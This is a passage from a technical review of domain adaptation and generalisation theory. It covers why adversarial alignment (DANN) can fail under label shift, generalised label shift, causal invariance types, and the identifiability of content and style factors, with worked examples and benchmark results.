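A classifier that is perfect on the training domain is wrong on every test point. The bound still holds, because $\lambda$ has risen. For the family of classifiers that output 1 on a single interval, the terms are:

| | Original inputs | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Half the divergence | 1 | 0 |
| Joint error $\lambda$ | 0 | 1 |
| Bound on test error, at zero training error | 1 | 1 |
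| Lowest possible test error, at zero training error | 0 | 1 |

The encoder removed the whole divergence, which DANN can measure, and the same amount reappeared in $\lambda$, which it cannot.

An encoder that still added 1 to the training inputs but sent each test input $x$ to $2 - x$ would have solved the problem. Both domains would again be uniform on $(0,1)$, and the labels would match as well. The two encoders have the same training error and domain loss, so DANN's objective does not favour the one that works. Which one training finds depends on the network's architecture and starting weights.

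Zhao and colleagues also proved an upper bound in which the distance between the two domains' labelling rules replaces $\lambda$. For this bound to be small, the representations have to match across domains, and a given representation has to correspond to the same label in both. The example violates the second condition, which nobody can check without test labels.

### Label shift and the minimum error

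In the example above the two classes are equally common in both domains. When class proportions differ, exact alignment does harm whichever encoder achieves it. Zhao and colleagues prove that

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\Big)^2$$

whenever the label distributions $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ are at least as far apart as the representations $Z_S$ and $Z_T$. Here $d_{JS}$ is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1. The idea behind the proof is that a classifier computes its predictions from the representation, so its predictions cannot differ more between domains than the representation does. If the true labels differ a lot and the predictions differ little, some predictions must be wrong.

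Suppose that the two classes split 50/50 in training and 90/10 at test. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between these is 0.147, so with perfectly aligned representations the two error rates must sum to at least 0.073. This is much weaker than what a direct argument gives. A classifier on an aligned representation predicts the first class equally often in both domains, say a fraction $q$ of the time. Its error is at least $|q - 0.5|$ in training and at least $|q - 0.9|$ at test, so the sum is at least 0.4. The same reasoning works for any number of classes and for partial alignment:

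$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge TV(Y_S, Y_T) - TV(Z_S, Z_T)$$

where $TV$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not tight. In their own example it gives 0, although the true sum is 1.

In PACS, the total variation distance between the class proportions of the sketches and those of the pooled photos, paintings and cartoons is 0.29. An adaptation method that aligned the sketches perfectly with that pool and classified every training image correctly could therefore classify at most 71% of the sketches correctly. ERM with a ResNet-50 reached 79% to 80% in the comparisons by Bui and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, without training on any sketches. A real adversary aligns the domains only approximately, and a method that succeeds on such data does so partly because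 its alignment is imperfect.

Zhao and colleagues tested the prediction by training DANN on pairs of the digit datasets MNIST, SVHN and USPS (digits scanned from US mail). In all four pairs, accuracy on the test domain rose within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy kept improving. The decline was steeper when they made the class proportions differ more between the two domains, for example by deleting 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and adapting to the full USPS set. They concluded that training the encoder and domain classifier for too long can hurt accuracy on the test domain.

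The experiment fits the theory but does not isolate the cause, because ordinary overfitting also makes test accuracy rise and then fall. Ganin and colleagues saw such a fall on office objects, and it was worse without the adversary. A lower bound on error also does not show that alignment makes a given model worse. A network that starts with a 45% error on the test domain can improve a good deal through alignment before its error reaches a minimum of 7%, or even 40%.

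### Lost information and missing overlap

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) reached similar conclusions at the same time and explained more generally why $\lambda$ can grow. Putting an encoder in front of a classifier restricts the functions they can compute together. Within this smaller set, the lowest joint error, $\lambda$, can only stay the same or rise, while the divergence can only stay the same or fall. Minimising training error plus divergence therefore may not minimise the bound.

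Their example uses two-dimensional inputs in a square centred on zero, and the label is 1 when the second coordinate is positive. The training data fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the test data fill the other two. The encoder may keep only one coordinate. Each coordinate alone has the same distribution in both domains, so either choice is invariant. In training, the first coordinate is negative exactly when the second is positive, so either choice also allows zero training error. At test, a classifier that uses the second coordinate is always right, and one that uses the first is always wrong. The available data do not favour either coordinate, so every method, adversarial or not, needs a further assumption to choose. Coloured MNIST presents the same choice between colour and shape, except that there the two features differ in how well they predict the training labels.

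The example also satisfies covariate shift, a common assumption that each input has the same label probabilities in both domains and only the frequency of inputs changes. An encoder can break this property by giving two different inputs the same vector. The label probability for that vector is then an average over the two, weighted by how common each input is in that domain. Only an invertible encoder, which never merges inputs, is guaranteed to preserve covariate shift. Johansson and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the encoder close to invertible and cite the reconstruction loss in DSN as one way to do so. This only partly supports DSN, because its label classifier uses only the content code, which may still merge inputs with different labels.

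A separate criticism is that matching distributions is stricter than necessary. If the training data cover every kind of input that occurs at test, a flexible classifier trained on enough data can be accurate everywhere, however different the proportions are. Yet a distance between distributions can be larger for such a problem than for one where part of the test domain is missing from training. Johansson and colleagues constructed a pair of problems in which this happens for the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance that MMD-AAE uses. They replaced the divergence in the bound with a measure of coverage:

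$$\varepsilon_T \le \mathbb{E}_S\big[w(z)\,\ell\big] + M\,d_{\text{supp}} + \eta$$

The loss $\ell$ is at most $M$. The weight $w(z)$ is the ratio of the test density to the training density at $z$, so training examples count more if their representations are more common at test. Where training data are too sparse for a reliable ratio, the weight is 1. The term $d_{\text{supp}}$ measures how much of the test data falls in those sparse regions. The last term, $\eta$, is the additional test error from information that the encoder discarded. It is zero if the encoder is invertible, but otherwise researchers cannot measure it, so even this bound is not fully measurable.

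Their experiments kept all ten MNIST digits in the training domain and removed one digit class after another from the test domain. In the simplest case, both domains consisted of ordinary MNIST images, so a network trained on the training domain needed no adaptation. DANN still got steadily worse as they removed more classes, because its objective spread the remaining test digits over the regions of the missing ones. With MNIST-M as the test domain, DANN helped when few classes were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than training without adaptation.

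Johansson and colleagues then froze DANN's encoder and retrained only the label classifier, using test labels. The retrained classifier performed nearly as well as a network trained entirely on labelled test data, so the encoder had kept most of the information about the digits. DANN had failed because its encoder mapped test digits to vectors that the original classifier had learned to associate with other classes, as in Zhao's example.

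### When the test domain is unseen

All these results assume unlabelled test data. For training domains $P_1, \dots, P_k$ and an unseen domain $Q$, the bound that Sicilia and colleagues adapted to domain generalisation reads in full

$$\varepsilon_Q(h) \le \lambda_\pi + \sum_i \pi_i\,\varepsilon_{P_i}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\min_{R \in \mathcal{O}} d(R, Q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,j} d(P_i, P_j)$$

The weights $\pi_i$ are fixed and sum to 1, and $\lambda_\pi$ is the weighted average of the joint errors between $Q$ and each training domain. $\mathcal{O}$ is the reference set. The adversary can reduce the last term, which gives some theoretical support for aligning photos, paintings and cartoons with one another.

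But the reference set changes during training. Sicilia and colleagues take $\mathcal{O}$ to be every distribution whose distance from each training domain is at most $\rho$, the largest distance between two training domains. This set includes all mixtures of the training domains and sometimes other distributions. As the adversary pulls the training domains together, $\rho$ shrinks and so does $\mathcal{O}$. The set may then lose the member closest to the sketches, which increases its distance from $Q$ even though the training domains are closer together. They therefore describe training as a balance between alignment and diversity.

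Aligning the training domains may not, by itself, reduce the sum of the two distance terms. Suppose that the training domains are photos, paintings and cartoons, the unseen domain is sketches, and every two of these four domains are at distance 1. The sketches then belong to $\mathcal{O}$, and the two terms add up to $0 + \tfrac12$. Now suppose that the adversary halves the distances between the training domains but leaves the sketches at distance 1 from each of them. Every member of $\mathcal{O}$ is then within 0.5 of each training domain, so the sketches are at least 0.5 from the nearest member. The two terms now add up to at least $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14$, which is no lower than before.

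The derivation explains why. Midway through their proof, Sicilia and colleagues derive a tighter bound that contains only the weighted average distance from $Q$ to the training domains. The distance between training domains enters when they split this average with the triangle inequality. Aligning the training domains can therefore lower the final, looser bound without lowering the tighter one. It helps on unseen sketches only if the encoder also brings the sketches closer to the training domains, and the theory doesn't predict when that happens. Sicilia and colleagues also assume that the joint errors stay small after encoding, so their bound does not address the problem that Zhao, Johansson and their colleagues identified.

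Their extension of DANN, called DANNCE, tries to keep the training domains diverse during alignment. It changes half of the training images by five small gradient steps that make the domain classifier's task easier, and penalises changes that alter the predicted label. The encoder then learns to confuse the domain classifier on these harder images. They selected hyperparameters by leaving out one training domain at a time and averaged three runs:

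| Dataset and network | ERM | DANN | DANNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, AlexNet | 71.9% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 78.7% | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| OfficeHome, ResNet-18 | 65.3% | 65.6% | 65.8% |

OfficeHome contains everyday objects in 65 classes and four styles. On the PACS sketches alone, DANNCE with a ResNet-18 reached 71.9%, DANN 70.0% and ERM 66.0%. DANNCE's gains over DANN average under one point, and the table has no error bars, so they only modestly support the idea of diversity. DANN's gain over ERM is larger, but this version of DANN also includes an entropy loss, which ERM lacks, so the adversary may not account for all of the gain.

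### Generalised label shift

One reply to the impossibility results is to demand less of the encoder. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, assume only that within each class the representation has the same distribution in the training and test domains:

$$P_S(z \mid y) = P_T(z \mid y) \quad \text{for every class } y$$

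Generalised label shift is class-conditional invariance extended to the test domain. Unlike marginal invariance, it allows a perfect classifier whatever the class proportions in each domain.

If the condition holds, they prove that the training and test errors sum to at most twice the balanced error rate, which is the error rate on the worst class in the training domain. The gap between the two errors also has a limit:

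$$|\varepsilon_S - \varepsilon_T| \le \lVert P_S(y) - P_T(y)\rVert_1 \times \text{balanced error rate}$$

The class proportions of the 50/50 and 90/10 domains differ by 0.8, summed over the two classes. If representations are aligned within each class, a classifier that misclassifies 5% of its worst class in training would lose at most 4 points of accuracy at test (0.8 × 5%). If the marginal distributions are perfectly aligned instead, the errors in the two domains must sum to at least 40%.

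Adaptation provides no test labels, so the classes can't be matched directly across domains. Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate how much more or less common each class is at test than in training, and weight the training images accordingly when the domain classifier compares the domains. Suppose two classes are equally common in training and a classifier is right 90% of the time on each. On a test domain with a 90/10 split, it predicts the first class for 82% of the images ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$). Its error rates are known from the training domain, so solving two linear equations recovers the true proportions and gives the classes weights of 1.8 and 0.2. Li, Tian and colleagues weighted classes for a similar reason, but only among labelled training domains.

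Weighting helped most where class proportions differed most between domains, as the theory predicts. Tachet des Combes and colleagues created 100 tasks from MNIST and USPS with different class proportions, and weighted DANN beat ordinary DANN on all of them, by 6.6 points on average. On the standard digit tasks, weighting raised accuracy from 93.2% to 94.9%. When they removed 70% of the images in half of the training classes, DANN fell to 83.2%, and the weighted version was 9.3 points better. The clearest evidence comes from an ablation on these unbalanced digits, in which adding the true class weights to the adversary's loss alone raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while adding them to the label loss alone raised it only to 84.5%. Weighting also removed the late decline that Zhao and colleagues had observed. Overfitting would not explain why weighting had this effect, so label shift probably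 did cause much of the decline.

These figures are the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires test labels, so the absolute numbers are optimistic. Reporting the best accuracy favours ordinary DANN, whose accuracy declines during training, so the comparison is if anything conservative.

The weights do not help in Zhao's one-dimensional example, where both classes are equally common in both domains. Every weight is therefore 1, and the weighted adversary is the same as the ordinary one. Matching the weighted distributions guarantees generalised label shift only if the classes form separate clusters that occupy the same regions in both domains, and checking this again requires test labels. The method also needs unlabelled test images to estimate the class proportions, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues leave domain generalisation to future work.

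### Which invariance fits which data

Class-conditional invariance is appropriate only for some data. *Counterfactual invariance* is the more fundamental requirement that a prediction stay the same if only the domain factor had been different, for instance if a nurse had taken the same photograph in a brighter room. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) develops this definition and derives consequences that researchers can measure in ordinary data. These consequences depend on the data's causal structure, so a method that suits one structure may not work for another.

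Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, build on that definition. In their model, domain factors affect the input but do not cause the label. The two are nevertheless correlated because of a hidden common cause, and only the distribution of that hidden cause changes between domains. They prove that every problem of this type has one of three causal structures, and each leaves something different unchanged:

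| Causal structure | Example | The same in every domain |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the label causes the content | Eye disease, from a photo of the retina | Content within each class |
| Confounded outcome: domain factor and label share a hidden cause, and the content may affect the label | Whether readers find a review helpful, from its text | Overall distribution of content |
| Confounded descendant: the content includes causes of the label | Disease, from medical tests that also depend on patient demographics | Probability of the label given the content |

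The retina example comes from a screening system that researchers deployed in eleven clinics in Thailand, where lighting, camera age and the use of eye drops varied. Staff might leave the room light on more often for patients with poor eyesight, and this habit could differ between clinics. The disease causes the damaged blood vessels, so among patients with the disease, the damage should look the same in every clinic. A class-conditional adversary is therefore appropriate, but a marginal one is not, because clinics with more sick patients have more images of damaged vessels. Object recognition usually has the same structure, since the object determines the shapes in the image. This is consistent with the better results of class-conditional adversaries on the PACS sketches.

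Online reviews call for marginal invariance instead. Suppose upbeat writers are more common in book reviews than in electronics reviews, and upbeat readers are quicker to call a review helpful. Mood then links writing style to the label, to a different degree for each product type, but the distribution of the content stays fixed. In the medical-test example, the stable quantity is the probability of the label given its causes, which is what IRM is designed to find.

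These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A representation of content alone satisfies the condition for its causal structure, but a representation that still contains domain factors may satisfy it too. The retina and review examples also show that each kind of invariance suits some datasets and conflicts with others, so a benchmark average over many datasets may hide real effects. Wang and Veitch add that whether an invariant representation is robust in new domains also depends on the causal structure, and that for some structures invariance doesn't guarantee robustness.

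Data augmentation has an advantage here because its guarantee does not depend on the structure. Wang and Veitch prove that, in all three cases, a predictor trained to treat every image and its altered copies alike will use only content and will be the best such predictor on the training data. The theorem requires that the alterations change only domain factors and cover every value those factors can take. This is a theoretical argument for training on translated images, as CAMEL and the method of Robey and colleagues do, but both conditions are hard to meet. Changing a bird's colour may change its species, and a GAN trained on photos, paintings and cartoons does not cover sketches.

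### Causal invariance with a few labelled test examples

Knowing which features are invariant may still help little when data are limited. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (June 2026) studied this in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* for linear regression with plenty of training data and a small labelled sample from the test domain. In one of their examples, a model predicts skin cancer from its causes and two symptoms. One symptom is known to behave differently in the test population, and the other may too. Causal knowledge then leaves two candidate predictors, one that uses only the causes and one that also uses the second symptom. The second predictor is better if that symptom is stable but may be much worse if it is not.

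The best candidate has to be identified from the labelled test sample. Kostin and colleagues prove that this is possible if the gap in test error between the best candidate and the others is at least of the order $\log K / n$, for $K$ candidates and $n$ labelled test examples. Below that gap, no algorithm can reliably pick the better one, even with two candidates and unlimited training data. Simple cross-validation may need a much larger gap, of the order $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 labelled examples, and ignoring constants, the two gaps are 0.01 and 0.1.

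When the gap is large enough, causal knowledge can, in favourable cases, reduce the number of labelled test examples needed to reach an excess error of $\epsilon$ with $d$ features from the order of $d/\epsilon$ to the order of $d$. Large shifts produce large gaps, so invariance is most useful when the domains differ most. To guard against harm, the algorithm discards any candidate that does clearly worse than a regression trained only on the test sample, and returns that regression if no candidate remains.

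Kostin and colleagues study subsets of given features, which is an easier problem than learning a representation from pixels with an adversary. Their setting is also easier than domain generalisation, where $n$ is zero and there are no test examples for choosing between the candidates. They give two reasons why ERM often beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. The training domains usually do not determine which features are invariant, and the invariant features, even when known, may predict the label poorly in the domain where the model has to work.

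## When content and domain factors can be identified from data

A domain adversary or a two-code model has to learn the right features from pixels. A training objective can guarantee this only if the hidden factors are identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions together allow only one answer for them, up to harmless relabelling. If two different splits into content and domain factors explain the training images equally well, more data and better optimisation won't show which is right.

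### Two codes for the same images

Suppose that one number $c$ describes the object in an image and another number $s$ describes its drawing style. Both are independent standard Gaussians, and a generator $g$ turns the pair into an image. Now define

$$z_c = \frac{c + s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_d = \frac{c - s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If $c$ and $s$ are independent standard Gaussians, rotating the pair by 45° gives two new variables that are also independent standard Gaussians. A second generator that undoes the rotation and then applies the original generator $g$ produces the same distribution of images. Any other angle gives another such model, so we cannot single out $c$ and $s$ from the images alone.

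The wrong choice reduces accuracy on a new domain. Let the label be 1 when $c > 0$. A classifier that uses only $z_c$ is right 75% of the time in training, but only about 52% in a domain where $s$ averages 3 instead of 0. A classifier that uses $c$ is always right in both domains.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that for any two or more independent continuous factors, Gaussian or not, infinitely many invertible maps mix every factor with every other and leave the overall distribution unchanged. To build one, they convert each factor into a standard Gaussian, multiply by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries, and convert back. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with supervised learning,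 where a nearest-neighbour classifier converges to the right answer as data grow, whereas even infinite unlabelled data are not enough to identify the factors. However, the theorem covers arbitrary data, and real images may have structure that leads a particular network towards the true factors.

To see whether that happens in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six variants of the variational autoencoder on seven mostly synthetic datasets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors. Settings that scored well on one dataset matched or beat a random choice on another only 59% of the time. Models that separated the factors better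 did not reliably need fewer labelled examples for a later task, although Locatello and colleagues warn that few of their models separated the factors well.

Domain generalisation starts with more information, because every training image has a class label and a domain label. In the Gaussian example, class labels distinguish $c$ from $z_c$, since only $c$ predicts the label perfectly. They don't help when a domain factor also predicts the label, as colour does in Coloured MNIST. The theorems showing that the factors can be identified therefore rely mainly on other information, either pairs of images with the same content or differences between domains.

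### Augmentations that change only the domain factors

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied pairs. They assume that every image $x = g(c, s)$ comes from exactly one combination of content and domain factors (which this literature calls style). An augmentation produces a second image $\tilde{x}$ with the same $c$ and a partly redrawn $s$. Each domain factor must have some chance of changing, though not in every pair. Content may influence style, so the two need not be independent. The encoder $\phi$ then minimises

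$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{x})\rVert^2 - H(\phi(x))$$

The first term pulls the codes of the two images together. The entropy $H$ rewards codes that spread out, which stops the encoder from giving every image the same code.

In the Gaussian example, take the code $\cos\theta\, c + \sin\theta\, s$ and redraw $s$ independently for the second image. The first term then equals $2\sin^2\theta$, which is 1 for the 45° rotation and zero only if the code is $c$ or $-c$. The general proof uses the same idea, since a code that depended on $s$ anywhere would differ between the two images in some fraction of pairs and so could not be optimal. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that $\phi(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$, so the code contains all the content and nothing else. Contrastive learning, which pulls the codes of two altered copies of an image together and pushes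 the codes of other images away, approximates this objective.

With simulated data that met the assumptions, the code predicted the true content almost perfectly, with $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) between 0.98 and 1.00. On rendered images of seven kinds of 3D object, the results depended on how the images were changed. When von Kügelgen and colleagues changed the factors directly and re-rendered the scene, a linear classifier always identified the object from the code. With ordinary image augmentations, its accuracy was 0.42 after colour distortion alone and 0.14, no better than guessing, after small crops alone. The crops preserved the background hue, and the encoder met the training objective by encoding that hue instead of the object. With crops and colour distortion together, accuracy was between 0.97 and 1.00.

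The theorem defines content as whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, so colour distortion makes colour a domain factor even when the label depends on it. For this reason, Von Kügelgen and colleagues urge particular care with medical images. In their simulations, a code with more dimensions than the content also stored some style, because that raised the entropy.

### Domains without matching pairs

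*Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses domain labels instead of matched pairs, which hardly exist for domains like those in PACS. In its model, the distribution of content is the same in every domain, while that of the domain factors varies. This rules out the 45° rotation. If $s$ averages 0 in one domain and 2 in another, the average of $z_c$ moves from 0 to 1.41, so $z_c$ cannot be the content.

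Their theorem recovers each domain factor separately, up to order and an invertible rescaling. It assumes that all the hidden factors are independent of one another within each domain, and that there are at least $2n_s + 1$ domains for $n_s$ domain factors, with distributions that vary in enough different ways. PACS has four domains, which is enough for one domain factor, but drawing style surely involves more than one. Shaoan Xie, Lingjing Kong and two co-authors made the same two assumptions in 2023 for image generation.

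Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, relaxed two earlier requirements. Content as a whole must be independent of the domain factors as a whole, but the factors within each group may depend on one another, and two domains can suffice. They look for an invertible encoder whose content code has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of the domain code within each domain.

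Shrestha and Fu also drop the assumption that the researcher knows how many content and domain factors exist. If the domain code is too large, it can hold the whole image while the content code stays constant, which satisfies both constraints. Among all encoders that satisfy the constraints, they pick the one whose domain code uses the fewest dimensions, which removes content from the domain code. They prove that the result holds as long as both codes are at least as large as the true factors, and they implement the method as a GAN with a sparsity penalty.

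When content is continuous and independent of style, no collection of domains satisfies the condition behind these results as stated. Shrestha and Fu call this condition domain variability and describe it as standard in this literature. It requires every set of content–style combinations to differ in probability between at least two domains, unless the set restricts content alone. Suppose that content is positive half the time, independently of style, and consider the images that are either positive and bright or negative and dark. If a fraction $p$ of a domain's images are bright, this set has probability $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12(1-p) = \tfrac12$, whatever $p$ is. The same argument applies to any continuous content, because some threshold splits it in half.

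This gap allows real errors. Suppose the content is two independent standard Gaussians, and the content code rotates them by an angle that grows with brightness. Rotation does not change their distribution, so the code has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of brightness. It satisfies both of Shrestha and Fu's constraints, whether there are two domains or two hundred, yet it gives the same object different codes in dark and bright images. The translator that turned photographed dogs into painted horses made a crude version of this error. If real networks avoid it, that is probably because they tend to learn simpler maps, the kind of inductive bias that Locatello and colleagues said researchers should make explicit.

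### Differential independence

Independence between content and domain factors is also a doubtful assumption about real images, because the light on an object depends on its shape. Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, replaced it with a condition on how the factors change the pixels. Consider a very small change in content and a very small change in the domain factors, starting from the same image. Each moves the image in some direction in pixel space, and the two directions must be at right angles:

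$$J_c^\top J_s = 0$$

Each column of the Jacobian $J_c$ gives the direction in which the image moves as one content factor changes, and each column of $J_s$ does the same for one domain factor. Content and domain factors may still be correlated across the dataset.

A three-pixel image makes the role of each condition visible. Two pixels equal the content factors $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the third equals $s$. All are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and only the average of $s$ differs between domains. The table compares the true factors with three wrong codes:

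| Content code | Domain code | Content code has the same distribution in every domain | Codes independent | Directions at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1, c_2$ | $s$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $(c_1+s)/\sqrt2,\; c_2$ | $(c_1-s)/\sqrt2$ | No | Yes | Yes |
| $c_1, c_2$ | $s + c_1$ | Yes | No | No |
| $c_1, c_2$ rotated by an angle that depends on $s$ | $s$ | Yes | Yes | No |

Distribution matching and orthogonality together rule out all three wrong codes here, while distribution matching and independence do not rule out the last one. If $s$ depended on the content, the independence requirement would also rule out the true factors.

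Timilsina and colleagues prove that their two requirements recover both content and domain factors up to invertible functions. Their proof for the content code uses Shrestha and Fu's argument, so it also needs the domain variability condition. They use the right angles only in the proof for the domain code, although the last row of the table suggests that these constrain the content code as well. That proof differentiates the same image with respect to $c$ under both the true generator and the learned one. Once the content code does not depend on $s$, the two generators have the same style directions. Content directions have no component along these, so the domain code cannot depend on content.

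They also consider generators that meet the condition only roughly. If the directions are within an angle $\xi$ of perpendicular, the effect of content on the domain code is at most

$$\frac{\sin \xi}{\sigma_{\min}}\,\lVert J_c \rVert$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest rate at which the learned image responds to the domain code. For $\xi = 10°$, $\sin\xi$ is 0.17. The leak can still be large if some part of the domain code barely affects the image.

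Their model, CSDI-GAN, generates images from random noise. One network turns noise into a content code, and another network for each domain turns noise into a domain code. Part of the noise feeds both, so the codes can be correlated. A shared generator combines them, and a discriminator for each domain compares the results with real images. A further loss keeps the code networks invertible, and the last one penalises directions that are not at right angles:

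$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert J_s^\top J_c\rVert_F^2}{\lVert J_c\rVert_F^2\,\lVert J_s\rVert_F^2 + \epsilon}\right]$$

The denominator stops the generator from lowering the loss by shrinking its response to both codes. Computing the full Jacobians for a 128×128 colour image would take 49,152 backward passes, one per pixel value. Timilsina and colleagues instead estimate the loss from a few random directions, using four per image in their experiments on faces.

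A test with known factors used two MNIST domains, one with coloured digits and the other with coloured backgrounds. Each digit appeared more often in seven of the ten colours, which made colour depend on content. Linear regression was then used to predict the digit from the content code and the colour from the domain code. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, and lower is better.

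| GAN | Digit from content code ($R^2$) | Colour from domain code ($R^2$) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent codes (Shrestha and Fu) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 26.3 |
| Correlated codes, no right-angle loss | 0.73 | 0.56 | 27.5 |
| CSDI-GAN | 0.77 | 0.90 | 23.8 |

The right-angle loss greatly improved the recovery of colour and barely changed the recovery of the digit. A linear regression may understate how well both were recovered, since the theorem allows the codes to be any invertible function of the true factors. The scores also don't measure how well the *content* code predicts colour, which matters most for a classifier on new domains, so a content code that held both digit and colour could score well in this table.

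The generated pictures show the mixing more directly. When Timilsina and colleagues fixed the domain code and varied the content code, the colour still changed in both comparison GANs. On photographs of animal faces, Shrestha and Fu's GAN produced a lion, a wolf and a leopard from a single domain code, and the GAN without the right-angle loss produced a tiger and a leopard. CSDI-GAN kept the same animal while its pose changed. It also translated animal faces between domains more realistically, with an FID of 7.1 against 10.5 for Shrestha and Fu's method.

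In that experiment the domains are cats, dogs and wild animals, so the model recovers pose as the "content" and puts species in the domain code. A classifier that had to name the animal would need the domain code, which most two-code models discard. All the unpaired theorems define content as the factors with the same distribution in every domain. The factors that determine the label fit this definition only when there is no label shift. PACS has label shift, so whether an image shows a house is partly a domain factor.

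### From the theorems to trained networks

These results describe the best possible solution with unlimited data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that real training solves a non-convex problem on a finite sample and only approximates the entropy term. They also assume continuous factors, but object classes are discrete. The GAN results also assume an ideal discriminator and generator.

Causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden variables that influence one another, has met similar obstacles. In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) list six assumptions behind the field's strong guarantees for general nonlinear data. Each change of environment must alter a single hidden variable, cut it off from its causes, come in a matched pair and make a large enough difference. The samples must also be independent, and the number of variables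 must be known. Acartürk and colleagues argue that real systems may not meet all six at once. They drop the first four and prove the weaker result that a block of variables can be recovered together, without separating its members.

Identifying a block of variables would be enough for domain generalisation, where a classifier needs content free of domain factors but doesn't need each factor separately. However, the theorem requires at least as many altered environments as variables in the block, and the block must include the causes of every variable in it. If the object influences the lighting, a block containing only domain factors does not meet the second condition.

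Even perfect identification of the content code does not bound the error in a new domain. The code is an unknown invertible function of the content, which is harmless because the label classifier trains on the code itself. But the error also depends on whether content predicts the label in the same way in the new domain, and whether the encoder still works there. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, address how to choose among the three invariances that Wang and Veitch matched to different causal structures. Enforcing the wrong one can remove the features that cause the label. While a representation learns to predict, their method measures how badly it violates each invariance, and gives most weight to the one the representation can satisfy without losing accuracy. Their guarantee requires training domains that differ in several specific ways, including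 in how the label depends on the input.

### A new domain that changes how content appears

Whether the encoder still works is the harder problem, because it can fail even when the training data satisfy every assumption about content and style. Take a two-pixel image

$$x_1 = c + \max(0,\, s - 3)^2, \qquad x_2 = s$$

and suppose that $s$ stays below 3 in every training domain. The first pixel then equals the content exactly, so an encoder that copies it has identified $c$ perfectly. A classifier that outputs 1 when $x_1 > 0$ makes no mistakes. In a new domain with $s = 5$, the first pixel is $c + 4$. The classifier now outputs 1 for almost every image and is right about half the time.

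The rule that turns $c$ and $s$ into an image is unchanged and still invertible. Subtracting $\max(0, x_2 - 3)^2$ from the first pixel would recover the content in every domain, but this corrected encoder and the simple one give identical codes on the training images. Therefore no training loss can distinguish them, whether it uses an adversary, paired images or an orthogonality constraint. The theorems guarantee that content can be identified only over the range of styles that the training domains cover.

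Sketches may differ more from the training domains. Fur texture is part of a dog's content in photos, paintings and many cartoons, but a line drawing may omit it. Two animals that differ only in their fur would then give the same sketch, and no encoder could use it to tell them apart.

In the two-pixel example, unlabelled images from the new domain would at least reveal the problem, because the first pixel would average 4 instead of 0. Kong and colleagues assume that such images are available, so their guarantee covers the test domain but does not apply to domain generalisation.

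## Controlled experiments in which every factor is known

Identifiability theorems describe ideal networks with unlimited data. To see how trained networks respond to a change in a domain factor, researchers often use image datasets in which every factor is known. A popular one is dSprites, which has 737,280 black-and-white images of a square, an ellipse or a heart, one for every combination of shape, size, orientation and position. A researcher can leave all large hearts out of training and then test the network on them. Nothing else differs between the two sets, so any drop in accuracy comes from the missing combination. In PACS, sketches differ from photos in line, colour, background and class frequencies at once, so it is hard to say which difference caused an error.

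Known factors also let researchers test the two links of the hypothesis separately. They can measure how well a representation separates the factors, then check whether better separation goes with better accuracy on the held-out images.

However, these images are far simpler than photographs. They have a handful of mostly independent factors, and every combination of values exists, whereas photographs have countless factors that nobody has labelled. A method can also outperform others because it happens to match how the researcher made the data, as random recolouring does when the domain factor is colour. A good result on shapes is therefore weak evidence about paintings or hospital scans. A failure is stronger evidence, since a network that confuses the size of a drawn heart with its shape has failed on a much easier problem than PACS.

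### Nineteen methods and three kinds of shift

Wiles and colleagues, whose 2021 study appeared at a conference in 2022, trained more than 85,000 models on six datasets. In each dataset they chose one factor as the label and another as the domain factor:

| Dataset | Images | Label | Domain factor | Values of the domain factor in training when some are unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Simple shapes, with colour added | Shape | Colour | 2 of 3 |
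| MPI3D | Objects on a robot arm | Shape | Object colour | 2 of 6 |
| Shapes3D | Objects in a synthetic room | Shape | Object colour | 2 of 10 |
| SmallNORB | Toys | Type of toy | Camera angle | 4 of 18 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue samples | Tumour or not | Hospital | 3 of 5 |
| iWildCam | Wildlife camera photos | Animal | Camera location | 245 of 324 |

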